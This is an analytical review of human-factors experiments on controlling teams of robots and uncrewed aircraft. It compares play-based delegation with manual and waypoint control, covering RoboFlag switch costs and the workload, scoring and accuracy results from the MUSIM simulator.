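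Furukawa could also have run a sharper test by rerunning the model with the same decision time for every interface. If the simulated workload had still matched the ratings just as well, extra time for choosing would not have been needed to explain them. If the simulated workload had been too low only for select-select, that would have been some evidence that choosing does take extra time. Recording how long operators pause before each order, with each interface and team size, would be more direct.

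### What operators do with group commands

The ratings and the simulation do not show how operators used the freedom to command several robots at once. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) provides some evidence from four experiments with 80 participants in total. It distinguishes a sequencing style, in which the operator attends to the robots one after another, from a playbook style, in which the operator gives orders to groups and steps in when something fails. The robots were simulated, and no participant commanded more than three, so the experiments cannot show what happens with eight.

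In one experiment, 23 participants guided three robots to goals that kept appearing at random places. They steered some robots directly and gave others only a general destination, which the robot reached by itself. The researchers had measured how a single robot's performance declines when its operator neglects it and improves with attention. They used these measurements to predict how quickly a team would finish if the operator served each robot in turn at the best possible rate.

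The predictions were close except in the most complex environment, where participants who had to steer two or three robots directly did better than predicted. They had stopped serving the robots in turn and instead spread them out, guided whichever had a goal nearby and ignored goals far from any robot. Goodrich and colleagues compare this to a "zone defense", in which each player guards an area rather than a particular opponent.

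These participants had too much to do and had not been given a group command, but they found a way to treat the robots as a team, which reduced their work. RoboFlag operators with eight robots could have done something similar, for instance by leaving half the team on patrol and attending only to the rest. If so, experienced or inventive operators might do well with almost any interface, which would also narrow the gap between flexible and restricted ones.

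When Goodrich and colleagues did provide a group command, few people used it. Each of the eleven participants used three robots to tag three wandering opponents, and a tag required two robots to be close to the same opponent at once. At random intervals, a game of Tetris replaced the robots on the screen, and the participant could not see or command them until the game ended. One command, Team-Move, sent the whole team to a new place. Each robot found its own way there, so in all but the simplest mazes the robots converged from different directions, which seems well suited to trapping an opponent.

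Very few participants used Team-Move when the robots stopped at the end of the move. Those who did were effective while they were paying attention to the robots but ineffective while they were playing Tetris. In another version, the robots automatically began to wander or follow an opponent after the move, and more participants used the command. Compared with a version that had the same automatic behaviors but no Team-Move, this one produced fewer contacts with opponents while participants were commanding the robots and many more while they were away. Participants seem to have spent more of their time planning, and their plans worked better while they were away from the robots.

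These comparisons are rough because there were only 11 participants and several features changed between versions. But they suggest why RoboFlag's all-waypoint interface was laborious. Sending the whole team somewhere with one order saves the operator time at first, but if the robots have nothing to do when they arrive, they all need new orders at once.

Delegating also makes it easier to overlook a robot that needs help. Goodrich and colleagues had 16 participants guide one robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. Participants sometimes steered the robot continuously and sometimes laid out waypoints for it to follow. They were significantly slower to notice that the robot had stopped when they used waypoints, but this difference disappeared when an alarm sounded and an icon flashed. An operator with eight robots has more of them to monitor. Part of the lost advantage in RoboFlag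 might therefore have come from poor monitoring, and better alerts might have restored it without changing what the operator could delegate.

The remaining experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the early RoboFlag results, because in it lower-level control made things worse. Thirty participants planned a mission in which three robots had to cross dangerous ground and reach three places at coordinated times. The software worked out feasible routes and their costs, where a higher cost meant more exposure to risk. Participants then chose a plan using one of four displays:

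- a graph of each robot's cost against its arrival time;
- a map of the dangerous areas, on which the participant could change one robot's route while the software adjusted the others;
- a list of feasible arrival times;
- bars showing the cost to each robot and to the team, which the participant could drag up or down.

With the map, participants reported significantly more workload on the NASA-TLX and made more mouse clicks, and their plans were significantly more costly than with any other display. The map's only advantage was that participants chose a plan faster when some areas were forbidden.

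Participants who used the map probably made poor plans because they altered routes by hand. The software automatically picked the lowest-cost route for any arrival time a participant chose, so changing that route could easily make it worse. Missing information is a less likely reason. The map showed routes and danger but not the cost that participants were supposed to minimize, but the list of arrival times did not show the cost either, and participants who used it still found lower-cost plans.

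Goodrich and colleagues concluded that an operator in charge of a group may do better to adjust its timing and acceptable risk than to redirect individual robots. In RoboFlag, however, participants benefited from being able to place robots themselves. The difference may be due to how much information the automation had. The route planner had the whole map and a precise criterion for comparing routes. Participants only had to choose a plan, and no opponent could disrupt it afterwards. RoboFlag's plays had to work against an opponent whose next move was not known in advance.

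## RoboFlag: time lost in switching between attack and defense

Furukawa assumed that the simulated operator would take longer to decide when an interface offered more options. Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman (2006), in *Human Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, timed real operators as they switched between attack and defense. Switching took longer when operators could use only plays than when they could choose freely between plays and manual control, even though the second interface offered more options.

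Twelve people each played 75 trials, commanding four, six or eight robots through one of five interfaces. These included manual control alone, plays alone and a free choice between the two. If the researchers divided the trials evenly, each person played five with every combination of interface and team size. Even with this many trials per person, a few unusual players among only 12 could shift the averages.

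### Calculating a switch cost

An order counts as a switch if its purpose differs from that of the order before it, as when an operator who has just sent a robot to attack tells another to defend. If both orders serve the same purpose, there is no switch. The time that matters is the interval from one order to the next. Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman illustrate the calculation with six actions, for which the mean switch time is 2.3 seconds and the mean no-switch time 1.0 second. The individual times below are invented, but they give the same two averages:

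| Order | Purpose | Seconds since the last order | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack | – | – |
| 2 | Attack | 0.9 | No switch |
| 3 | Defend | 2.1 | Switch |
| 4 | Defend | 1.1 | No switch |
| 5 | Attack | 2.6 | Switch |
| 6 | Defend | 2.2 | Switch |

mean switch time = (2.1 + 2.6 + 2.2) / 3 = 2.3 seconds

mean no-switch time = (0.9 + 1.1) / 2 = 1.0 second

switch cost = 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3 seconds

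The subtraction removes the effect of anything that slows every order equally. For example, an operator who is clumsy with a mouse will have longer intervals of both types, but the difference between them will stay the same.

The procedure follows one that Altmann and Trafton (2004) used in *Task Interruption*. They had 96 students plan missions for simulated tanks and occasionally interrupted them for 30 to 45 seconds to classify objects on a radar screen. After an interruption, the students took 3.8 seconds to make their first move in the tank task, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary moves.

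Psychologists had been measuring much smaller switch costs for years. In the usual laboratory experiment, people respond to simple stimuli under one rule or another, and each response takes a few hundred milliseconds. Altmann and Trafton point out that changing rules adds a fraction of that time, whereas in complex tasks the switch cost can amount to seconds. According to *The Random Soldier Kinematogram* (2026), the small delay persists after practice, and even when people know which task is coming and have time to prepare. The same paper notes that most of these experiments use stimuli unlike those in military work, so their results are a poor guide to how many seconds a RoboFlag operator will lose.

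### How much time the operators lost

Across all the interfaces, switches between attack and defense took 4.59 seconds and other orders took 1.87 seconds, a difference of about 2.7 seconds. When switching, the operator may have to move the mouse farther to reach a different command or part of the field, but this explains only about 0.6 seconds of the difference, which leaves at least two seconds to account for.

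A switch took 2.47 seconds with manual control, 4.40 with free choice and 6.55 with plays only. These times include however long an ordinary order took with the same interface, so they overstate the time lost in switching. If ordinary orders also took longer with plays than with manual control, the difference in time lost between the two would be smaller than the roughly four-second difference in their switch times.

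Waypoints are also harder to classify than plays. A play called "circle defense" is plainly defensive, but a waypoint has no such label, so a researcher has to judge its purpose by something else, such as where it sends the robot. Misclassified orders would mix switches with non-switches and bring the two averages closer together, which could make the time lost in manual switches look somewhat shorter than it was.

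Missions lasted longer with plays only than with manual control, although plays are meant to save the operator time. Manual control may still have been harder work, since participants in the experiment with eight interfaces had found waypoint-only control more laborious than plays. An operator who has to control the vehicles for hours might reasonably prefer plays, even if missions take longer.

Missions were shorter with free choice, but the gain was only marginally significant, just missing the usual threshold. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, reported that the flexible interface reduced mission time despite the switching, but did not mention that the evidence was marginal. A designer who read only the review would think the case for flexible control stronger than it was. The 2005 experiments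 are better evidence that having both kinds of control helps, and this study of switching adds only a little.

### What operators were doing in those seconds

Operators switching from attack to defense needed some time to think, because they had to drop one plan, decide that another was now more urgent and choose a robot to carry it out. Operators using manual control with waypoints also had to give up the attack and plan a defense, and they completed the whole switch, including the mouse movement, in 2.47 seconds on average. If the rethinking takes the same time with either interface, it can account for at most 2.47 of the 6.55 seconds the switch took with plays, and the other four or so must have another cause.

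The rethinking involved in a switch may differ between manual control and choosing plays. An operator placing a defender by hand only has to decide where it should go now, and can correct the position a moment later. Choosing a play is harder because the operator has to imagine what the robot will do over the next half minute, and a mistake has worse consequences if there is no manual control to fall back on.

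The operator may also have lost track of the robots. Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman had reason to expect this, because Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) had described switch cost in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* as the time a person needs to regain awareness of a robot after neglecting it. A robot that works by itself can be left alone for longer, so its operator has more to catch up on.

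Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. Some steered with a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and others laid out a series of waypoints. Between turns with a robot, the students guided a second one or did arithmetic. The researchers then measured how soon the neglected robot began to make better progress toward its goal. Robots under joystick control reached their best performance much sooner than the others.

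This fits the idea that automation makes people slower to resume control, but the comparison has weaknesses. Crandall and colleagues used the moment the robot's performance began to improve to estimate the time lost in switching, and they warned that the estimate might not always be accurate. It includes the time the robot takes to respond as well as the time the person takes to understand the situation. Also, students with a joystick could return to a robot after 10 seconds, whereas the experimenters kept those using waypoints away for 10 to 60 seconds, so some of them had more to catch up on.

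The map stayed visible in RoboFlag, so operators could watch the defenders while ordering an attack and could see every robot when they decided to switch. Yet the average switch took 4.59 seconds, longer than the 3.8 seconds that Altmann and Trafton's students needed to resume a task they had not seen for half a minute or more. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it is odd that the RoboFlag operators were slower even though they had never left the game.

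The long switch times are less odd if operators were sometimes just waiting for a play to develop. Suppose an operator orders three robots to attack, with a second between orders, and then watches for six seconds to see whether they get through. An opponent slips past, and the operator orders a defense half a second later. The calculation gives a switch time of 6.5 seconds, although the operator took only half a second to react. The one-second gaps between the attack orders count as no-switch times, which makes the apparent time lost in switching even larger.

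Subtracting the no-switch time does not remove this error, because operators tend to pause before they switch. They give similar orders in a batch, let them run, and change tactics when they see the outcome. Operators using waypoints have less reason to wait, since a robot that reaches its point needs another order whether or not they change tactics. Waiting could therefore explain much of the difference between plays and manual control, even if switching took no extra mental effort.

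Altmann and Trafton's procedure is much less open to this objection. They started timing when the radar task ended and the tank task reappeared, at which point participants had every reason to act, whereas RoboFlag had no such moment. To measure how long an operator takes to switch mentally from attack to defense, an experimenter would have to start timing at an event that calls for defense, such as an opponent crossing the centerline, and stop at the first defensive order. Eye tracking would also help show whether the operator spent the interval watching the attackers, searching the field or looking for a button.

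Time spent waiting before a switch may do no harm. The robots keep attacking while an operator with plays watches, but several may stand still while a manual operator pauses for as long. An interface with longer switch times can therefore still be the better one. In this experiment, however, plays-only missions also took longer, so not all of the waiting was harmless. Either operators missed opportunities during the delays, or the plays themselves were slow, which lengthened both the missions and the pauses.

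### The number of robots made no difference

Squire and Parasuraman (2010), in *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision*, again used a simulated game of capture-the-flag, varying the level of automation and the number of robots on the team (four or eight). As before, participants were faster when they repeated the same task than when they chose to switch to a different one. Switching took longer at the high level of automation than at the low one, but the number of robots did not affect the switch cost.

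The agreement on automation is reassuring because 12 people is a small sample. But the two studies used much the same game, and Parasuraman worked on both. If waiting for plays to develop inflated the switch times in 2006, it could easily have done so again in 2010. The second study therefore makes it more likely that the delay is real, but doesn't show what causes it.

The lack of a detected effect of team size is more informative about the cause. If operators spent most of the interval locating all their robots, checking eight should have taken longer than checking four. The result therefore counts against a full search of the field at every switch. Operators may still have checked one or two robots or waited for a play to develop, since either would take about as long with eight robots as with four. A small effect of team size may also have gone undetected.

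The finding also bears on the suggestion that flexible interfaces lost their advantage with eight robots in 2005 because the operators were overloaded. If they were, one might expect them to take longer over each change of tactics, and the 2010 study gives no sign of it. But a larger team could still lose more time in total by requiring more switches:

total time lost = number of switches × switch cost

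At 2.7 seconds per switch, an operator loses 27 seconds in a mission with ten switches and 54 seconds in one with twenty. The overload explanation could still hold in this form if operators with eight robots did change tactics more often. Squire and Parasuraman advised designers to consider how automation affects switching as well as how many vehicles one person can supervise, and this advice applies in either case.

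### Why free choice fell in the middle

It is tempting to treat the 4.40 seconds with free choice as a measure of decision overhead, since the operator had to choose between a play and a waypoint before giving the order. But simple averaging could produce the same number. Suppose that operators with free choice made some switches with plays and the rest with waypoints, and that each type took exactly as long as it did when it was the only one available. If *p* is the share made with plays, the average should be:

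average switch time = 2.47 × (1 − *p*) + 6.55 × *p*

This equals 4.40 when *p* is about 0.47, so an operator who used plays for slightly fewer than half of the switches would have had the observed average without spending any time choosing between the two methods.

The interpretation of this result depends on the share of switches that operators actually made with plays. If they used plays for only a quarter of their switches, the formula predicts about 3.5 seconds, and the remaining 0.9 seconds could be time spent choosing. If they used plays for three-quarters, it predicts about 5.5 seconds, and free choice would have saved more than a second per switch.

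Such a saving is quite possible, because operators do not choose at random. An operator with both kinds of control can use a waypoint in an emergency, when a play would be too slow or clumsy, and keep plays for when nothing is urgent. Having the choice would then shorten the switches that matter most, and could do so even if each choice took some thought. The average switching time would not show either the time saved in emergencies or the time spent choosing.

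Under mixed control, an operator may switch from attack to defense, from a play to a waypoint, or make both changes with one order. Chen and colleagues describe changes of task and changes of strategy as separate findings of the 2006 study, each of which slowed responses by several seconds. If the two delays add up, an operator who abandons an attacking play to place a defender by hand incurs both, just when flexible control is supposed to be most useful. If the operator can reconsider the tactics and the method together, the second change may add very little delay.

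### When somebody else decides

RoboFlag operators chose when to switch, which psychologists call voluntary switching. In cued switching, a signal determines the next task. People are slower after a switch in both cases, according to *The impact of food stimuli and fasting on cognitive control in task switching* (2023), so choosing when to switch does not eliminate the delay, though it may reduce it. Operators in the field will often not have that choice, because they will have to switch when an alarm sounds or a commander tells them to.

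Lewis, Chien and colleagues (2014) tested something similar in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. Participants searched a simulated building for victims with a team of robots that followed planned routes but sometimes broke down. One interface listed every broken-down robot and let the operator choose which to help. Another showed one breakdown at a time, in the order they occurred, and hid the rest until the operator had dealt with it.

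In the first experiment, with 30 participants and six robots, participants who could choose the order of repairs were about 16 percent quicker to select a robot once a victim had appeared on its camera, even though all breakdowns were equally hard to fix and the order should not have mattered. The second experiment had another 30 participants, eight robots and breakdowns of varying difficulty. Participants who could choose fixed an average of 17.8 robots, compared with 15.7 for those who had to follow the order of occurrence, but they also overlooked more victims (15 compared with 11).

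Lewis and colleagues suggest that people switch less efficiently when the choice is not their own, and that a single alarm gives them little idea of what the other robots are doing, so they have to regain awareness each time. When the researchers showed the quickest repair first, participants fixed 17 robots. This order tended to group similar breakdowns, which the researchers think may have made switching easier. But people who do the shortest jobs first will finish more of them in 15 minutes even if switching is no easier.

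These results suggest that a RoboFlag operator ordered to switch from attack to defense might need more thinking time than the participants did. The measured interval could still be shorter, because the operator would not wait to see how the attack turned out.

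## Army and NASA simulations: plays compared with tools, scripts and manual control

RoboFlag operators watched robots on a map and decided where to send them. The operator of an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft also has to point a camera, recognize what it shows and sometimes fire a weapon. US Army and NASA researchers studied plays in a simulator that includes these tasks. Plays sped up a complicated attack procedure and helped operators keep track of traffic, but in the experiment with the fullest published results, they were not significantly better than manual control overall.

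### The MUSIM simulator

The Multiple UAV Simulator, or MUSIM, is an Army program for controlling several uncrewed aircraft from one workstation. The version that Fern and colleagues used simulates up to five fixed-wing aircraft, each with a camera that can turn and zoom. The software holds their speed and altitude constant. The left half of the screen shows a map and a chat window, and the right half shows video from every aircraft. The operator draws routes on the map with a mouse and moves the cameras with a hand controller, which also has buttons for marking or tracking a vehicle, aiming a laser and firing.

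Manual control therefore involves more in MUSIM than in RoboFlag. The operator sets waypoints for each aircraft and points each camera by hand. To attack a vehicle, the operator must also open a weapons menu and prepare the laser and missile in the right order.

Plays combine these jobs, so that one command can set an aircraft's flight path, camera and weapons. Fern and colleagues provided three:

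| Play | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Surveillance | Sends one or more aircraft to circle near chosen places and points their cameras at them |
| Route Recon | Works out a flight path around a road from the aircraft's current position and sweeps the camera along the road |
| Prosecute Target | Locks the cameras of the assigned aircraft on a target and puts a laser and a weapon on standby |

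"Prosecute" is the military term for attacking a target. The operator can assign particular aircraft to a play or let the software choose from those the operator controls, but the software never fires by itself.

### Plays, scripts and tools

An early MUSIM experiment compared three sizes of command. Fern and Shively (2009) published it as *A Comparison of Varying Levels of Automation on the Supervisory Control of Multiple UASs*. Shively and Sadler, in *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, a later slide presentation, list what the operator had to do to attack a target in each condition:

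| Condition | The operator's steps |
|---|---|
| Tools | Arm the laser, aim it at the target, send the coordinates to the armed aircraft, switch to that aircraft, arm the missile, fire |
| Scripts | Run the "Lase" script, switch aircraft, arm the weapons, fire |
| Plays | Select "Prosecute Target", fire |

The number of steps falls from six to four to two. A script automates a sequence on a single aircraft, so the operator still has to coordinate the aircraft that aims the laser with the one that carries the missile. The play handles that coordination too. Because the play covers more vehicles and more of the task than a script, the experiment cannot separate the benefits of these two differences.

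Operators using plays found and attacked targets fastest, scored more correct hits on a secondary task and rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX. The presentation shows these results as bar charts, without exact averages, the number of participants or any statistical tests, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

The shorter attack times are unsurprising, since selecting one play takes less time than working through several menus. Better performance on the secondary task is more informative because it suggests plays left operators with spare attention. But the Prosecute Target play fitted the job exactly, so Fern and Shively's comparison does not show what happens when no play fits.

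The researchers also tried plays outside the laboratory. Slides by Shively and Sadler describe a flight demonstration at Fort Ord, California, in April 2009, in which delegation software controlled a real uncrewed helicopter, a real ground rover and two simulated aircraft. A second demonstration in May 2011 used the same type of helicopter, a small fixed-wing aircraft and two simulated aircraft. The slides list reduced workload among the features of the 2009 demonstration but mention no comparison with another way of controlling the vehicles. Unlike the simulations, the demonstrations are evidence that plays can run on real vehicles of different kinds.

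### Two operators sharing a pool of aircraft

In the larger experiment, which Fern and colleagues published in 2018, two people shared a pool of aircraft. The researchers recruited six pairs of friends or coworkers, all men between 19 and 25. None had flown aircraft or served in the military, but all played video games for at least ten hours a week, which may have made them better at the task than most beginners.

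One member of each pair watched a building entrance in a city, and the other watched a suburban road. They started each mission with three or five aircraft between them. Either could request an aircraft that the other was using, but the other had to approve the transfer. Both could always see the video from every aircraft.

The participants' most important task was to attack high-value targets. These were ordinary military trucks until a gun suddenly appeared in the back. Before attacking, a participant had to find and track the target with a second aircraft's camera to confirm what it was. The other tasks, in order of priority, were to track military trucks, mark civilian vehicles as friendly and answer chat messages about the mission.

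The pairs worked under three conditions. Under manual control they set every flight path and moved every camera themselves. In another condition they also had the three plays. In the third they had "tools", but the word means something different from what it meant in 2009. These were aids for managing the cameras:

- a line-of-sight display, which showed where each camera was pointing and which aircraft would have a good view of a given spot;
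- a zoom lock, which kept the same area of ground in view as the aircraft moved;
- a coupling command, which made two or more cameras look at the same point and move together.

Each participant flew 12 missions of eight minutes, four in each condition. The main results were as follows:

| Measure | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value targets correctly attacked | 56% | 32% | 60% |
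| Time to attack in the city | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a chat message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |

Participants tracked 59 percent of military trucks on average, with no significant difference between conditions.

The 12 participants completed 144 individual missions, but these provide less evidence than 144 independent results would, because partners shared aircraft and could help or hinder each other. As Fern and colleagues describe it, the statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between pairs. One unusually good or bad pair out of six could have affected every average in the table.

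### What plays sped up

Plays halved the time to attack a target in the city but made no significant difference on the road. The rule about the second camera probably explains this. In the city, tall buildings blocked the view and many other vehicles looked like possible targets, so operators struggled to find the same truck again with another camera. The Prosecute Target play pointed the second camera automatically. On the open road, operators could do this almost as quickly by hand.

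The camera tools also halved the time. Participants who coupled two cameras could also bring the second onto the target without searching for it. Most of the time saved in the city therefore probably came from pointing one camera automatically, which a designer could provide without a playbook. The plays added accuracy, since participants who used them attacked nearly twice as many targets correctly as those who used the tools.

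The attack times also need caution because a target that nobody attacked has no attack time. The statistics suggest that only about half of the missions contributed a time to the analysis. If participants with the camera tools completed mainly the easy attacks, their average would look fast even if the tools helped little with the hard ones. This is less of a problem when comparing plays with manual control, because participants attacked similar shares of the targets with both.

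The improvement in civilian marking from 58 to 66 percent is between two and three more vehicles per mission, out of 30. No play could mark a vehicle, so participants still had to center it in the picture and press a button. But the Surveillance and Route Recon plays kept cameras pointed where vehicles appeared, which reduced the searching participants had to do.

Participants in the plays condition must therefore have kept some manual control, as participants did with the combined interface in the second RoboFlag experiment of 2005. Fern and colleagues tested what plays add to manual control but did not include a condition with plays alone, so their results cannot show how much participants benefited from being able to point a camera themselves.

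### Extra options that made people worse

The camera tools are a rare case in which more options led to worse results. Participants correctly attacked 32 percent of high-value targets when they had the tools, compared with 56 percent under manual control, even though they could have ignored the tools and worked manually. Fern and colleagues had expected the tools to help.

They suggest that each play had an obvious use, whereas participants had to work out when a tool would help. Someone watching a building knows what "Surveillance" is for, but it is less obvious when to couple two cameras or lock the zoom. Participants had only a briefing and two practice missions to learn the tools. Many thought the tools had made their attacks worse, although they rated the tools as easy to use.

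This explanation supports the idea of decision overhead. It also suggests that how clearly each option fits a task matters more than the number of options, since participants had three plays and three tools. But Fern and colleagues did not measure how long participants spent deciding. A tool may also have interfered with the attack directly. For instance, a participant who forgot that two cameras were coupled could have moved one off the target while adjusting the other.

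Participants scored higher overall with five aircraft than with three, and the benefit did not depend significantly on the type of control. Civilian marking improved more in the city (from 47 to 60 percent) than on the road (from 62 to 70 percent). Every attack needed two cameras, so a pair with three aircraft had only one aircraft left for all its other work during an attack.

These results do not contradict the RoboFlag finding that flexible interfaces lost their advantage with eight robots. Flexible interfaces still helped a single RoboFlag operator with four robots, and two people with five aircraft average only two and a half each.

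### How the mission score worked

Fern and colleagues combined the four tasks into a score with the points below. The right-hand columns show a mission with three high-value targets and seven military trucks, which is in the middle of the range that participants faced:

| Task | Points if correct | Points lost if wrong | Number in mission | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a high-value target | 50 | 100 | 3 | 150 |
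| Track a military truck | 20 | 10 | 7 | 140 |
| Mark a civilian vehicle | 5 | 2 | 30 | 150 |
| Answer a chat message | 10 | 5 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | | | | 500 |

In the attack task, firing on any vehicle that is not a high-value target counts as wrong and loses 100 points, twice what a correct strike earns. Missing a high-value target only forfeits the 50 points available for it. A participant who did everything else perfectly but fired once on the wrong vehicle would score 400 out of 500, or 80 percent.

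This makes caution worthwhile. If *p* is the probability that a vehicle is a real target, the expected gain from firing is:

expected points = 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

The result is positive only if *p* is greater than two-thirds, so a participant trying to maximize the score should attack only when at least that sure. Participants could see the points table throughout, and some may have let doubtful targets go because of it, so a low attack rate does not always indicate poor control.

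Fern and colleagues write in their abstract that plays produced the "highest composite score", which may leave readers thinking that plays had a proven overall lead. Out of a maximum of 1, plays averaged 0.662, manual control 0.616 and the camera tools 0.475. Plays and manual control both scored significantly higher than the tools, but the difference between plays and manual control was not statistically significant. This was so even though the researchers used the least significant difference test, which finds differences relatively easily because it does not correct for the number of comparisons.

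The published averages also do not add up to these scores. Applying the points table to the success rates in each condition, and using the overall tracking rate of 59 percent for both, gives the following for the 500-point mission. It assumes that participants answered every chat message correctly if they answered at all, and that nobody fired on a wrong vehicle:

| Task | Plays | Manual |
|---|---|---|
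| High-value targets | 90.6 | 84.3 |
| Military trucks | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Civilian vehicles | 79.0 | 62.4 |
| Chat messages | 19.3 | 28.0 |
| Total | 242.8 | 228.6 |

These totals are about 49 and 46 percent of the maximum, far below the published 66 and 62 percent, and any wrong strikes would lower them further. Either the researchers did not calculate the score as they describe, or some of the published figures are wrong.

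In this calculation, plays score about 14 points higher, gaining about 17 points on civilian marking and 6 on high-value targets but losing about 9 on chat messages. One additional wrong strike in every seven missions would eliminate this lead. Fern and colleagues do not report how many wrong strikes participants made in each condition.

The score also leaves out speed, which was the clearest advantage of plays over manual control. Fern and colleagues point out that including it would have favored plays further. How much speed should count depends on the mission. Thirty seconds could determine whether an armed truck reaches a friendly patrol, but they matter little if the truck is parked.

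### Why workload ratings did not fall

Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX after every mission. Ratings averaged about half of the scale for each type of control, with no significant difference between them. In the 2009 experiment, by contrast, plays had the lowest ratings.

One reason may be that the plays automated only a small part of the job. In the city, they saved about 31 seconds per attack. In an eight-minute mission with three high-value targets, a participant who attacked 60 percent of them would save less than a minute. Participants spent most of the remaining time watching for vehicles and marking or tracking them, which they still did by hand. They may also have used the time they saved to mark more vehicles, in which case plays improved their results without making them less busy. With only 12 participants, the experiment could also have been too small to detect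 a modest fall in workload.

Fern and colleagues treated civilian marking as a secondary task and took the better results with plays as a possible sign that participants had more attention to spare. This inference is weak because plays helped with marking directly, by putting the cameras in the right place, so participants could have marked more vehicles without having any spare attention.

The chat messages are a better test because no play could answer them, but the results are mixed. Participants replied about five seconds sooner with plays than under manual control but answered fewer messages, roughly 3.3 out of six compared with 3.9. Both results may have occurred because participants using plays answered only the messages they noticed at once, since ignored messages have no reply time and don't raise the average.

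Fern and colleagues suggest that plays and tools led participants to concentrate on the video and look less at the rest of the screen. Manual control made them use more of the display, so they may have been more likely to notice a new message. The difference was less than one message per mission, and Fern and colleagues thought that it might disappear with practice. If it persisted, it would work against one purpose of delegation, which is to give the operator more time for other tasks.

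### Recent experiments with other robots

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 also compare higher-level commands with more direct control, though none uses MUSIM's combination of aircraft, cameras and weapons. Their workload results conflict, partly because the more direct method varies so much between experiments.

In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 participants moved a swarm of robots by controlling one helper robot that herded the others like a sheepdog. They either steered the helper directly or gave it higher-level herding commands. The average NASA-TLX workload rating on a 21-point scale was 9.66 with the herding commands and 11.87 with direct steering. The difference was highly significant and did not depend on how tightly the swarm kept together.

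This is a fairly clean test of abstraction, because the participant commanded the same single robot either way. With the higher-level commands, participants still had to watch the shape of the flock and decide when to switch commands. Evidently this was less work than steering continuously. But continuous steering is more laborious than the waypoint control in RoboFlag or MUSIM, so plays can save less work when the alternative is waypoints.

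Workload hardly changed overall in *HORUS* (2025), which tested a mixed-reality interface for managing several mobile robots. Participants who could send robots to goals finished about 23 percent faster than those who could only steer them. Their average workload was 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.48 for steering. But these similar totals conceal differences in the individual ratings:

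| Rating | Goals | Steering only |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Time pressure | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Effort | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Participants who could set goals tended to send the robots to different areas, while those who had to steer often dealt with one robot at a time. The goal-based interface may have replaced some frustrating manual work with more planning, which would explain why mental demand was higher but total workload was not. The individual ratings varied widely between participants, so these differences are suggestive at best. If the same thing happened in MUSIM, the overall ratings that Fern and colleagues report would not show it.

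The largest reduction in workload comes from *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), in which operators used a large language model to turn instructions into plans for a swarm. The average mission took 463 seconds, compared with 1,295 seconds by the manual method, which meant writing code. The NASA-TLX score was 28.3 out of 100 instead of 71.2. The experiment shows that giving instructions in ordinary language is much easier than programming a swarm during an emergency, but it provides little evidence for choosing between plays and waypoints.

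It also tested whether operators should be able to correct the plan during the mission, for example by telling the swarm to avoid an area after a weather warning. Such corrections raised the success rate from 62 to 94 percent. Their effect on workload is uncertain because the paper's text reports a rise from 28.3 to 42.8 when operators could give feedback, but its results table has the two figures the other way round. The better results took substantially more work from operators if the text is right, but if the table is right, being able to correct the plan made the job easier, perhaps because operators spent less time dealing with plans that had gone wrong.

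## Army simulations: events that no play fits

The plays in MUSIM worked well for the tasks they were designed for. Fern and colleagues had predicted that the value of plays would depend on how well the available ones suited the task, while the camera tools would help more generally. In the field, operators will also face non-optimal play events, for which no available play works well. An operator who is used to plays might then call an unsuitable one, notice its failure late, or be too out of practice to take over manually. In work sponsored by the US Army, researchers used MUSIM to test whether these problems occur. In the experiment with the clearest results, operators who had both plays and manual control responded to such an event fastest.

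### Why plays might leave an operator unprepared

In a 2011 conference paper on delegation when plays fit badly, Miller, Shaw and colleagues named four things that might affect performance: complacency, expectation, loss of training and automation bias. These overlap but predict somewhat different mistakes.

Complacency would make the operator slow to notice a problem, because someone who has watched a dozen patrols go well may hardly look at the next one.

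Expectations can mislead even an operator who is looking. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues study what drone pilots need to step in when automation does something unexpected. They use the perceptual cycle model, in which people's beliefs direct where they look and what they see corrects those beliefs. An operator who believes that a play is working may look only where a working play would show results, and so miss evidence that it has failed.

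Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, which is dangerous when other information contradicts the system. A MUSIM operator with this bias who let the software choose the aircraft for a play might accept one with a building blocking its view, even though its video clearly shows a wall.

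Loss of training affects an operator's skill at manual control. The operator may see at once that no play will work and correctly decide to take manual control, but then struggle with menus last used months ago.

General research on automation also gives reason to take these risks seriously. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when others still hold them responsible for the outcome. It cites an earlier finding by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy that people cannot simply forget a task once they have automated it.

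The case for playbooks rests on the opposite expectation, that planning with plays keeps operators engaged. An engaged operator may quickly notice when a plan no longer makes sense. Both accounts are plausible, and a non-optimal play event is a good way to test them.

### How a play can fail to fit

Miller, Shaw and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of these events. It covers situations in which no play exists for the behavior the operator needs, and others in which plays exist but fit poorly. A play can also fit well when the operator calls it and stop fitting later. The following examples are invented, but they use the three plays that Fern and colleagues provided in MUSIM:

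| Event | What the plays can do | What the operator can do by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A crewed helicopter needs the airspace over the city, so the drones must leave | No play sends drones out of an area | Draw a new route for each drone |
| A commander wants a civilian van followed wherever it goes | Prosecute Target would keep cameras on the van, but it would also put a laser and a weapon on standby | Center a camera on the van and press the tracking button |
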